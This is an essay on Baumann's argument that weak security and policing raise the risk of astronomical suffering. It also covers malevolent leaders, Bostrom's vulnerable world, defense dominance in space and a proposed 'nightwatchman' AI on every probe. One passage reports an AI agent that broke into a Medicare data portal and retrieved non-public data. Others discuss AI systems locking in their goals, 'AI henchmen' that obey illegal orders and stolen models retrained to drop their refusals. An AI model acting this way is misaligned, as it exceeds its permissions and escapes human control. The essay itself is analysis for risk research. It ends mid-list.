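# Inadequate security and law enforcement as a risk factor for suffering risks

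## What does Baumann claim, and how has the claim changed?

Suffering risks (s-risks) are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind a distant future in which civilisation may have spread through space or learned to build artificial minds that can feel pain. One of these writers is Tobias Baumann, a mathematician by training who, according to Baumann's *About Me* page, co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Magnus Vinding.

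Baumann argues that s-risks become more likely when nobody can stop "bad actors", his term for people, groups, states or AI systems that would cause serious harm if unrestrained. He first made the argument in February 2019, under the heading "Inadequate security and law enforcement". In 2022 he moved it under a wider heading about conflict.

### What counts as an s-risk

In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) reserves the term "s-risk" for suffering that would exceed today's by several orders of magnitude, which means at least a hundredfold and probably much more. Factory farming, which kills some 70 billion land animals a year, and the atrocities of twentieth-century dictators both fall short of that threshold.

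An older definition, from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor in 2016, refers to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to the suffering one expects in the future anyway. Baumann (2017) gives both definitions in a set of questions and answers and does not choose between them.

In *Review of the book*, Mat Rozas (2023) of the University of Santiago de Compostela objects to both the high threshold and the counting of total suffering. Rozas imagines a universe full of wonderful lives, each with a few minutes of very mild discomfort. With enough lives, the total discomfort is astronomical, so this happy universe would count as a serious s-risk. Rozas would rather define s-risks as possible futures with "substantial amounts of suffering". The argument that weak enforcement is a risk factor would then be close to a truism, since failures of policing let people cause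 substantial suffering all the time. Weak policing alone is not enough under Baumann's definition, because something else has to expand a crime from the scale of a country to the scale of many planets.

S-risks also differ from existential risks, which cover human extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe but would contain no suffering. If a thriving civilisation depended on huge numbers of computer processes that suffer, it would face an s-risk without having lost its potential. Baumann adds that the distinction depends on what "potential" means. Someone who thinks a cosmic future has value only if it is free of severe suffering will count every s-risk as an existential risk too.

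Baumann sorts s-risks by the way the suffering comes about:

- In an agential s-risk, some agent causes the suffering on purpose, from cruelty, for revenge or to carry out a threat. A sadistic dictator with astronomical means is the plainest example.
- In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product of some other goal. An AI system might simulate vast numbers of minds in order to study human psychology, and the simulated minds might suffer.
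- In a natural s-risk, no powerful agent plays a part. Wild animals might be starving and eating one another on a great many planets.

Baumann sorts s-risks by their cause rather than by who suffers. If humans brought wildlife to other planets while making those planets habitable, he would class the animals' suffering as incidental. He worries least about natural s-risks, because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on the scale of an s-risk. Others have adopted his categories, including DiGiovanni in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, a long introduction from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group also concerned with s-risks.

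### Why risk factors and not scenarios

Baumann takes the idea of a risk factor from disaster planning. A risk factor makes a disaster more likely or more severe without being the disaster itself. *Risk factors for s-risks* (Baumann, 2019) gives the example of bad governance, which does not cause any particular disaster but can hinder the response and so increase the damage. Weak enforcement could make a disaster more likely by letting a harmful project begin, and more severe by letting the project run for longer.

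Baumann works with risk factors because detailed scenarios of the far future are highly speculative. The typology adds two considerations. One is availability bias. People treat examples that come easily to mind as more typical than they are, so someone who spends a long time on one vivid scenario will probably overrate it. The other is that the most important s-risks may be ones nobody has thought of. Scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb, and Baumann acknowledges that all his examples together might make up only a small fraction of the total risk. A society that can restrain dangerous actors has some protection even against schemes no one has imagined.

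Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that s-risks deserve concern because they could arise by many independent routes, which makes the chance of at least one well above the chance of any single one. If ten independent routes each have a one in a thousand chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is close to one in a hundred. But if all ten depend on a single cause, and occur together or not at all, the chance stays at one in a thousand. Risk factors are shared causes of this sort. To the extent that weak enforcement lies behind many of the routes, they are not independent, and their number raises the overall probability less than it would if they were. Weak enforcement is also a better target in that case, because improving enforcement would block several routes at once.

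Rozas reports that Baumann, in his later book, puts the probability of s-risks at no less than 0.001. This figure is a judgment, because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate it.

The move to risk factors also does not eliminate the need for scenarios. Calling weak enforcement a risk factor for s-risks requires some picture of an actor who wants to do harm, has the technology to do it on an enormous scale, and would have stopped if someone had been able to intervene. The advantage of Baumann's approach is that this picture can be rough.

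### The four factors of 2019

Baumann wrote the essay for his own website and shared it on an online forum on 13 February 2019. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* is the same text, cross-posted to a blog where the group's researchers explore their own ideas. The essay names four risk factors.

"Advanced technological capabilities" is the simplest risk factor. A civilisation that never leaves Earth can produce only a limited amount of suffering, while one that settles space multiplies the number of beings who might suffer. Computer simulations detailed enough to contain feeling minds would have a similar effect. Baumann adds that he does not think technology or space settlement is bad in itself.

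Under "Lack of efforts to prevent s-risks", he describes three ways a society might fail to act. People may not see the danger in time, and some s-risks may be impossible to prevent once the suffering has started. Rivals in an arms race may skimp on safety for fear of falling behind. Or those in power may know about the danger and not care, especially if the victims are animals or artificial minds.

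"Polarisation and divergence of values" concerns a future in which powerful groups share few or no moral values. Such groups find it hard to compromise, even on measures against suffering that require little of them, and their conflicts may escalate. A wide spread of values also makes it more likely that someone will hold very bad ones, including a wish to hurt others out of hatred, sadism or vengeance.

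In discussing "Inadequate security and law enforcement", Baumann observes that human civilisation contains many actors with very different goals, some of whom want to harm others. He assumes this will remain true, so much depends on whether anyone can stop them. He describes a range of ways in which security could fail. The worst is "a complete breakdown of the rule of law", along with the institutions that uphold it. At the mild end, the courts and the police still function but have limited capacity for preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping a harmful act before someone carries it out, as opposed to punishing the culprit afterwards. Preventive policing might fall short simply because the means of surveillance and interception are not reliable enough.

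The mild end makes the claim much broader than the heading suggests. A country can have honest judges, low crime and a well-paid police force and still have inadequate security in Baumann's sense if it has no way to catch a rare and very destructive act in time. By that standard, every existing country probably falls short to some degree. Baumann points to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that the whole world is in such a state and calls it the "semi-anarchic default condition".

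As one example, Baumann writes that if powerful autonomous AI agents become widespread, it is unclear whether or how anyone could police them adequately. He also connects this risk factor with military technology and the balance between attack and defense, where he thinks strong defenses may be the greater worry.

Baumann says little about how likely any of this is. He lists the probability of each factor, and the best practical ways to reduce it, among the questions for further research. He guesses that the factors are worse in combination than the sum of their separate effects.

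Baumann also notes in a footnote that the argument presupposes many actors. If a single agent one day came to control everything, such as a unified artificial general intelligence (an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's), this risk factor "may not be relevant". But he thinks it "not-too-unlikely" that a world of many actors will persist for a very long time. He adds that even if a single agent does take control, earlier actors will have shaped it, so security in the earlier period still matters for what comes later.

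The second reply is stronger because it holds however soon the single controller arrives. If a violent faction builds the system that ends up in charge, then enforcement failed to stop that faction, and the results are permanent. Neither reply helps once a cruel controller is in place, because nobody is left to enforce laws against it and the danger comes from the controller's own character.

### The 2022 revision and the book

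Baumann's 2019 essay listed "inadequate security and law enforcement" as a risk factor of its own. When he revised the list in 2022, the year he published *Avoiding the Worst*, he renamed it "insufficient security against bad actors" and made it part of a factor called "Conflict and hostility". Malevolent actors, whom he defines as people with strongly psychopathic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits, became a separate factor.

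The 2019 section began with the existence of actors who want to do harm, then discussed who could stop them. The revision separates these topics. It gives the most dangerous kind of actor a separate heading and groups the failure to restrain bad actors with the hostilities in which they operate. The problem case in the 2019 footnote, a sadist who has taken control of everything, also fits better in the revision, because it plainly belongs under malevolent actors even though no police could stop such a person.

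In 2020, between the two versions, Baumann and Althaus wrote about how to reduce risks from malevolent people in power. Baumann's typology, which he also updated in 2022, refers readers to that work and calls malevolent traits in powerful individuals "a key factor" that makes agential s-risks worse. The dates are consistent with this work having led him to redraw the list, but they do not establish it.

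Baumann announced *Avoiding the Worst*, a 105-page book, as the first comprehensive introduction to s-risks. He wrote it mainly for longtermist effective altruists, people who try to do good by evidence and careful reasoning and who give great weight to the far future. The book has eleven chapters in three parts. Chapter 7 has the same title as the essay, "Risk factors for s-risks", and opens the part on how to reduce s-risks, followed by chapters on moral advocacy, better politics and emerging technologies. In the book, then, Baumann uses the factors as a starting point for deciding what to do.

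By Rozas's account, Baumann gives most attention to moral advocacy, in the hope that people in the future will care about preventing s-risks. He also favours political reforms that would make conflict and instability less likely, such as a gradual move from presidential to parliamentary systems. His recommendations have little to do with police forces, but he still raises security when he discusses new technologies, warning that political instability could set off arms races or let malevolent agents get hold of the means to do harm. This fits the revised list, which groups security with conflict.

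### Which s-risks it bears on

Policing can't prevent natural s-risks, because no one causes them. Its effect on incidental s-risks depends on what the law forbids. Factory farming is legal in most of the world, so better enforcement of existing law would leave nearly all of it in place. The problem there is indifference, which Baumann lists under the lack of prevention efforts. Enforcement would matter if a future society banned, say, the creation of suffering digital minds and a company kept creating them for profit.

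Inadequate security and law enforcement bear directly on agential s-risks. Baumann expects sadists to remain a small minority in the future and suggests that "social pressures or legal protections" might keep them in check. Without these, a small minority may be enough to cause an s-risk if technology multiplies the harm each of them can do. DiGiovanni similarly writes that AI systems with vengeful motives, or with goals directed at increasing suffering, could cause an s-risk if they gained enough power to keep other agents from interfering.

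## How could weak enforcement lead to suffering on an astronomical scale?

Baumann's argument has four steps. Some actors would cause great harm if they could. Technology gives at least one of them the means. Norms, laws and police fail to stop that actor. The harm is then either vast from the start or lasts long enough to become vast. All four steps have to hold, so the whole sequence can't be more likely than its least likely step.

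### Malevolent people with powerful technology

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, make the fullest case for the first two steps. They describe the people they worry about by means of four overlapping traits, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism is a habit of manipulating and deceiving others, with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth.
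- Narcissism combines an inflated sense of one's own importance with a craving for admiration and little empathy.
- Psychopathy involves callousness, boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt.
- Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain.

Most people have a little of some of these traits, and enjoying a rival politician's embarrassment does not make anyone malevolent.

Malevolent people are rare, but they may be more common among powerful people. Narcissists and Machiavellians often crave power, and their traits may help them get it. DiGiovanni adds that because the four traits tend to occur together, someone who wants others to suffer may also be unusually good at manipulating people.

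Ordinary policing would probably miss the most dangerous malevolent people. Althaus and Baumann argue that such people have good impulse control, so they avoid both criminal convictions and psychiatric diagnoses. The two researchers quote Kaja Perina's observation that most studies of psychopaths use prison inmates, and so only include those who were caught. Interviews and questionnaires are also little help, because a clever subject can lie. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests of malevolence that nobody can cheat.

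They describe several ways in which a malevolent person with advanced AI could bring about a catastrophe:

- Recklessness. Dark traits, psychopathy above all, go with extreme risk-taking. A reckless head of an AI project might ignore warning signs and release a system whose goals differ from those its makers intended.
- Threats. Malevolent people probably have fewer qualms about making threats and less interest in peaceful bargaining, so their conflicts are more likely to escalate. AI systems might pick up the same habits from them.
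- Cruelty. A sadist in power could use new technology to create suffering on an unprecedented scale.
- Permanent rule. A dictator with obedient AI, and with the means to copy a human mind into a computer and so escape death, might gain control of Earth and eventually of the observable universe.

Recklessness has the weakest connection with s-risks. An AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone without causing suffering on an astronomical scale, whereas permanent rule by a sadist would be an s-risk.

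The evidence for these claims is thin. Althaus and Baumann themselves call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers, such as great-power war and political extremism, "fairly weak". On threats, they cite work by Ullrich and colleagues on a group of criminal offenders, 45% of whom had convictions for robbery or extortion. Antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among these offenders as in a control group. This links the disorder to crime but is little evidence of how a head of government would bargain.

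The historical record is similarly hard to interpret. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed dark traits and presided over mass killing, but political instability and extremist ideology might explain the killing better. Historians may also look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann reply that some autocrats, such as Atatürk and Gorbachev, governed comparatively well, which suggests that character matters where one person holds most of the power. The comparison can't settle the question, because there are so few cases and the leaders weren't selected at random. Even if it could, it would show only what malevolent leaders do with the resources of a country.

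### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The idea that laws and police might fail to cope with new technology owes much to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

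Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to build one. Governments could have banned nuclear physics, but someone would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it. Sooner or later extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed cities.

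His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
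- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, particularly when their vital security interests are involved.
- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Because people's motivations vary widely, some people will be the harmful actors Baumann describes, and the limits on policing and governance explain why no one stops them. Bostrom considers his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Much of the dispute over the paper is about his proposed remedies, which include far more surveillance.

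### From devastation to astronomical suffering

Baumann says that large parts of Bostrom's analysis carry over to s-risks. The reasoning about policing does, but Bostrom is concerned with a different kind of disaster. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. That would be an unprecedented horror but still fall far short of an s-risk. It might even make s-risks less likely for a time, because a ruined civilisation can't settle other planets or run vast simulations.

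Destroying a civilisation also requires less than tormenting one. A bomb or a virus can kill quickly, and the attacker doesn't need to survive. Astronomical suffering requires enormous numbers of victims who stay alive or go on existing in computers, which takes energy, machines, and someone or something to keep them running. Other people would also have longer to intervene. The main worry here is therefore an actor who takes power and keeps it, rather than the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

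Lock-in could turn a brief failure of policing into suffering on an astronomical scale. As DiGiovanni explains, an AI system with fixed goals has reason to protect them, because a successor with different goals would pursue something else. The first AI able to defeat its rivals and make its goals permanent could therefore determine what happens for a very long time. If those goals involved hurting others, the harm from one lapse in enforcement would be permanent, and space settlement would multiply the victims.

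In a footnote to his 2019 essay, which the Center on Long-Term Risk republished, Baumann says that for existential risks, the order in which technologies arrive matters most. Humanity might, for instance, invent a deadly weapon before any defence against it. For s-risks, he thinks the important period comes later, once technology has matured and every possible invention exists. On this view, a temporary gap in policing matters mainly if it leads to lock-in, because later generations could otherwise repair the damage.

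DiGiovanni also gives two reasons to think s-risks are very improbable. Nobody has direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards goals other than more suffering. Both reasons are strongest against the final step of the argument, which has the least historical evidence to support it.

### How the risk factors compound

Baumann guesses that a world with all four risk factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because a society can partly compensate for one weakness if the rest of it works well. Even if people held bitterly opposed values and few cared about preventing s-risks, a well-enforced ban on deliberate cruelty and on threats of it could prevent the worst outcomes.

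Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Baumann's, that 1,000 actors could cause a catastrophe and each has a 0.1% chance of trying. If enforcement stops 99% of attempts, each actor has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1%. The table shows how this changes when enforcement gets worse, when technology spreads to more actors, and when both happen.

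| Capable actors | Attempts stopped | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 90% | about 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99% | about 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 90% | about 63% |

A fall from 99% to 90% lets ten times as many attempts through. Either change alone adds about 8.5 percentage points to the risk, but both together add about 62, rather than the 17 they would add if the effects simply added up. The risk in a world with both problems is more than six times as high as in a world with only one, which fits Baumann's guess.

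The guess is wrong when the risk is already high. If the number of actors in the last row of the table grew tenfold again, a catastrophe would be almost certain. Abolishing enforcement altogether would have the same effect, so doing both could hardly raise the risk further. This kind of compounding therefore occurs only if a catastrophe is unlikely to begin with, as most writers on s-risks assume it is.

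The calculation also assumes that the actors are independent and that enforcement fails at random. Suppose instead that enforcement works perfectly in nine worlds out of ten and collapses completely in the tenth, so that it still stops 90% of attempts on average. With 10,000 actors, the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 10%, but about ten attempts succeed in the world where enforcement collapses. That world is closer to what Baumann calls the worst case, a complete breakdown of the rule of law.

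The example also assumes that every success causes an equally severe catastrophe. If better technology made each success more harmful, the expected suffering would grow faster than the percentages in the table. The example covers only a single period. If the 1% in the first row were the risk per decade, the risk of at least one catastrophe over a thousand years would be about 63%, even if enforcement stayed as good as it was at the start.

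### Policing AI agents

Baumann's doubt about policing concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The assumption of independence is also less plausible for agents, because a company can run many copies of one model, and a flaw in the model will be present in all of them.

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how slowly people can discover and report an AI agent's misconduct. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, OpenAI was running an agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public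 data there.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI told the Australians that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. On 28 September, it apologised for the incident and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

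The incident shows that the government depended on the company to notice and report the breach. It is not evidence of an s-risk, since the agent was looking for spending figures and nothing suggests that it was trying to hurt anyone. According to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), Australia plans to make such reports compulsory. A reporting rule could have shortened the four weeks or more between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but it would not have shortened the period of up to 54 days before the discovery or stopped the agent.

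To prevent such acts, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The law would impose duties directly on the agents, without making them legal persons or giving them rights. Anyone who wanted to use an agent in a high-stakes setting would first have to show that it follows the law.

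The proposal responds to a weakness in punishment. A human official may refuse an illegal order for fear of prison, but an AI agent has no such fear. Unless it is designed to obey the law, an agent loyal to its user has reason to obey only when breaking the law might get the user into trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen" and think there may be a market for them. AI henchmen could also help the malevolent leaders whom Althaus and Baumann describe. An aspiring dictator now needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse to help, and AI henchmen could replace them.

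O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if agents reliably followed the law, the state would need much less law enforcement to control them. That would partly answer Baumann's doubt, because much of the prevention would happen in the agent's design. But they leave important questions open, including which laws agents must follow and how much legal risk an agent may take. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not attempt to state a consensus.

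Existing law may also be poorly suited to AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful when AI systems do it at superhuman speed or scale. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software.

### Theft of AI models

Someone who steals an AI model may be able to remove even well-designed restraints. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, so anyone who copies the file gets the model's abilities without paying to train it, and may be able to retrain it so that it no longer refuses illegal orders. A hacker motivated only by money could sell the stolen model to someone malevolent.

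In the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies strengthen their protection against hacking and their internal checks and balances, so that no malevolent actor can gain unchecked control of a powerful AI. Protection against hacking keeps outsiders away from the model, while internal checks constrain people who already have access, such as the chief executive. These checks may matter more if Althaus and Baumann are right that malevolent people are good at gaining positions of power.

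Security matters more as AI systems follow instructions more reliably, because a thief gains little from a model that no one can control. AI alignment researchers try to make systems do what their designers intend, and DiGiovanni warns that success could give malevolent people reliable control over a powerful technology.

DiGiovanni counts security within AI companies among the more robust ways to reduce s-risks, partly because narrow measures have fewer unintended effects than attempts to change society as a whole. But securing one company's model doesn't stop a hostile government from training its own, and it protects the model just as well when the people inside the company are the danger.

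## Why could strong defenses be more dangerous than strong weapons?

The offense-defense balance compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to defend. In the essay that the Center on Long-Term Risk republished, Baumann sketches how this balance has shifted. A Stone Age tribe could ambush its neighbours and kill them all, while a medieval army had to besiege a castle before it could harm anyone inside. Modern weapons have presumably moved the advantage back towards the attacker. Baumann adds that these are vague impressions and that he is not an expert on military history.

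People usually worry about strong weapons because they can give rivals a reason to attack even if both would prefer peace. If each can destroy the other in a surprise attack, whoever strikes first survives. Strong defenses remove this incentive to strike first.

Baumann thinks strong defenses are also dangerous, and may be a bigger concern for s-risks than strong weapons. People often hold back from doing harm because others could use force against them. An actor whom nobody can successfully attack has no such fear, and nobody can step in once the harm has begun. For example, neighbours could not stop the lord of an impregnable castle from abusing the prisoners in his dungeon.

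"Security" can therefore mean protection from invasion, which strong defenses provide, or protection of people from their own ruler, which strong defenses make harder for outsiders to provide. Baumann considers security in a world of separate, well-defended territories adequate in the first sense but inadequate in the second.

### What harm remains

Defense dominance is a state of technology in which attackers can hardly ever take a defended territory. Outsiders need not fear conquest, but a cruel ruler can still harm the ruler's own subjects, the animals on the ruler's farms and any digital minds the ruler creates. Digital minds matter most for s-risks because someone with enough computers could create new victims without capturing anyone. Only the energy and matter in the territory would limit the number of these victims, and the territory might be a whole galaxy.

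Outsiders would still face some dangers. A ruler who can't invade could threaten to torture minds at home unless others made concessions, which might work on anyone who cared about those minds. Some physical disasters would also cross every border. In vacuum decay, a speculative example, a bubble expanding at the speed of light would destroy every particle it reached. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that 100 billion settled star systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of such risks every century. But vacuum decay would leave nobody to suffer, so it is not an s-risk.

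Whether strong defenses are worse than strong weapons depends on who would win the wars. Suppose sadists rule ten of 1,000 equal territories. With perfect defenses, those ten remain places of torment. If attack is easy and one ruler eventually conquers everyone, with each equally likely to win, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 territories become places of torment and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number of such territories is ten in both cases.

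Strong offense leads to less suffering if the decent majority would band together to depose the sadists, but strong defense does if sadists are better at conquest or keener on it. Althaus and Baumann's work on malevolent leaders gives some reason to expect the second case, since it links dark traits with a craving for power. The argument therefore supports little more than Baumann's claim that strong defenses "may" be the bigger concern.

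### Enforcement across light-years

Baumann thinks strong defenses are "not unlikely" if civilisation spreads through the universe without a single government, because the distances between galaxies would make attacks difficult. PulseAugur's *Intergalactic war theory suggests defense dominance, shaping cosmic future* summarises a podcast episode on Beren Millidge's analysis of such wars, which also concludes from known physics that defenders would have the advantage, so each galaxy would belong to whoever got there first.

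Distance also delays news of a crime. Torres, who writes on existential risk, gives some figures in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). The star Gliese 581 is about 20 light-years away, so a radio signal takes 20 years to arrive and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light takes about 80. If settlers there began torturing digital minds, Earth would find out 20 years later and its police would arrive about a century after the crime began. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so help from Earth would arrive at least five million years after a crime there.

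How much communication delay a government can survive is uncertain. According to a note in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, Kevin Kohler has pointed out that past empires held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. Milan Ćirković is more optimistic in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He considers delays of minutes or hours within the solar system trivial, and compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. That comparison is too generous by Kohler's figure, since even a ten-year delay is about forty times longer than those past empires survived. Both views are compatible with law enforcement within the solar system, but neither suggests that a distant government could police another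 galaxy.

### Torres's wars and Ćirković's reply

Torres argues that these distances would lead to catastrophic wars. Settlers on different worlds would become less alike, partly through natural selection but mostly by altering their own bodies and brains. Their languages and beliefs would diverge until they could hardly understand one another, and some might doubt that the others were conscious. Each civilisation would arm itself for protection, and its neighbours would arm in turn because they would see this as preparation for an attack. Scholars of international relations call this spiral the security dilemma.

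On Earth, one way to keep the peace is a state strong enough to enforce it, which the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a "Leviathan". Torres thinks a cosmic Leviathan would be useless, like a police force that takes three weeks to respond to a robbery. Deterrence would also fail, because the victim of an attack might not know which of perhaps billions of species to strike back at, and because new weapons have often arrived before any defense against them. Even a peaceful civilisation might then destroy a neighbour as a precaution.

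In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), John Danaher reconstructs the argument that peace in space requires some kind of Leviathan, that none is possible, and that settling space therefore brings a danger of catastrophic war that nobody can rule out. Danaher accepts that such a war is possible but thinks isolation would make it less likely. Hobbes's wars start when people compete for the same scarce resources, and colonies that share nothing and rarely communicate have little to fight over. Danaher asks why he should care what his neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. That indifference would help keep the peace, but it would also leave a cruel ruler's victims without outside help.

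Ćirković's reply to Torres makes a similar case in more detail:

- Aggression comes from natural selection, and beings who have moved beyond biological evolution would probably leave much of it behind.
- Defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of several orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supplies and the concentration of forces.
- Plunder would be pointless, since desperate defenders could destroy whatever the attackers came for, and billions of undefended stars would be available elsewhere.
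- A weapon that scattered a galaxy's stars would have to release as much energy as the complete conversion of more than 3,000 suns. The destruction would take tens or hundreds of millions of years.

These are good reasons to doubt that wars of conquest would be common, but the argument about defenders also supports Baumann. If planetary systems are nearly impossible to conquer, that includes systems whose rulers torture their subjects. Torres's argument depends on weapons outpacing defenses, while Baumann's scenario requires only a cruel ruler whose neighbours can't invade, so it could happen without a war.

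Torres also raises a danger that doesn't involve war. In a passage Ćirković quotes, Torres expects that someone, somewhere, would run simulations in which billions of minds suffer terribly. Ćirković objects that Torres ignores the good that other simulations might do, and that wild animals will go on suffering whether or not humans settle space. Both objections are about whether space settlement would be good on balance, not about how anyone would stop the simulations.

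Ćirković also expects competition to eliminate senseless goals. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would lose to one that cared about making spaceships, which would fill the universe with its descendants. But defense dominance weakens that process, because a civilisation with terrible values might keep the stars it already has even if it lost the race for empty ones.

### An enforcer on every probe

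If the police would arrive too late, they could travel with the settlers. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which the organisation's newsletter credits to Mia Taylor, develops this idea. It builds on a passing remark in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project. This nonprofit wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were already thinking about something very similar in 2022, according to *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*.

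Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI called the nightwatchman. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property. The AI would enforce a short universal code that requires respect for property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Settlers would otherwise govern themselves.

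The nightwatchman would have to remain stronger than anyone in its colony. It would monitor the growth of industry and check every new superintelligence, so that none could interfere with it. It or a trusted delegate would probably have to audit how people used their computers, since a computer running tormented minds may look like any other from outside. No probe could leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman, so the code would spread to every later colony. Legitimate authorities could update the code, for example after a universal vote, until the expansion of the universe prevented messages from reaching distant settlements.

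Taylor argues that the nightwatchman must act before harm occurs because punishment would come too late or never. News might take millions of years to reach the neighbours, who would probably rather strengthen their own defenses than send an expedition. Nobody could punish anyone for causing vacuum decay. The nightwatchman must also be present from the start, because rogue settlers might outrun or overpower one that arrived later. Probes that travel very slowly or can't copy themselves could go without one.

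A nightwatchman could also enforce agreements between distant civilisations. Taylor imagines Earl on Earth making a deal with Andy in Andromeda and learning only two million years later that Andy has been cheating. With a nightwatchman at each end, they could trust each other. That might matter for s-risks, because people who can't threaten a cruel ruler might still offer one something in return for stopping. But such deals could also encourage others to threaten cruelty.

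As in the earlier example of many independent actors, Taylor considers it a "statistical inevitability" that some star systems will go wrong, even if the chance for each is tiny. The nightwatchmen should therefore be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and all time, is far below one. With 100 billion settled systems, a failure rate of one in a billion would still mean about 100 failures. Taylor accepts that no one can build anything so reliable today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will eventually make it possible.

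### The drawbacks Taylor concedes

The proposal is itself a form of lock-in. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress forever, while rogue actors would find loopholes in one that was too narrow or rewrite one that was too easy to change. A ban on astronomical suffering would be especially hard to get right, because someone would have to decide which animals and computer programs can suffer. If the code left out a kind of mind that can suffer, people who made such minds could lawfully torture any number of them.

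If the nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug could also endanger every colony at once, because each would be the strongest power in its star system. Using different designs would avoid that, but each added design makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. For s-risks, a mixture seems safer, because a faulty design would expose only some colonies.

Surveillance would have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial facility in every star system. Taylor hopes that individuals could escape personal monitoring, and suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart for a disaster such as vacuum decay to spread between them. Most lives might be lived after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance.

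Taylor notes that switching off the nightwatchmen "would not prevent suffering risks". A cruel ruler in an isolated galaxy could still torment everyone in it, so a society that wanted lasting protection would have to keep the nightwatchmen running. Their surveillance would then cover most of the people who ever live.

Taylor would not trust any current government with such power, because technology that catches terrorists can also catch dissidents. The proposal depends on building AI systems that provably enforce the universal code and nothing more. Taylor says Forethought would probably oppose it without strong guarantees of this.

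A reader commenting on *A nightwatchman on every probe* in an online forum suggested that people first expand within the solar system, increasing their resources tenfold at a time and examining what went wrong after each step. By the time anyone left for another star, they would know much more about the failures a nightwatchman had to prevent. This would test the system where people could still repair it, although some failures might appear only after centuries of isolation.

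### The case for waiting

Caleb Peppiatt wrote *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) during a research internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering. The book argues that humanity should not begin irreversible expansion into space until it has shown that safeguards against suffering work. Peppiatt holds that one ought not to take an action now if it meets four conditions:

- The action is effectively irreversible.
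- It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe, meaning that the probability is reliably above zero.
- Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
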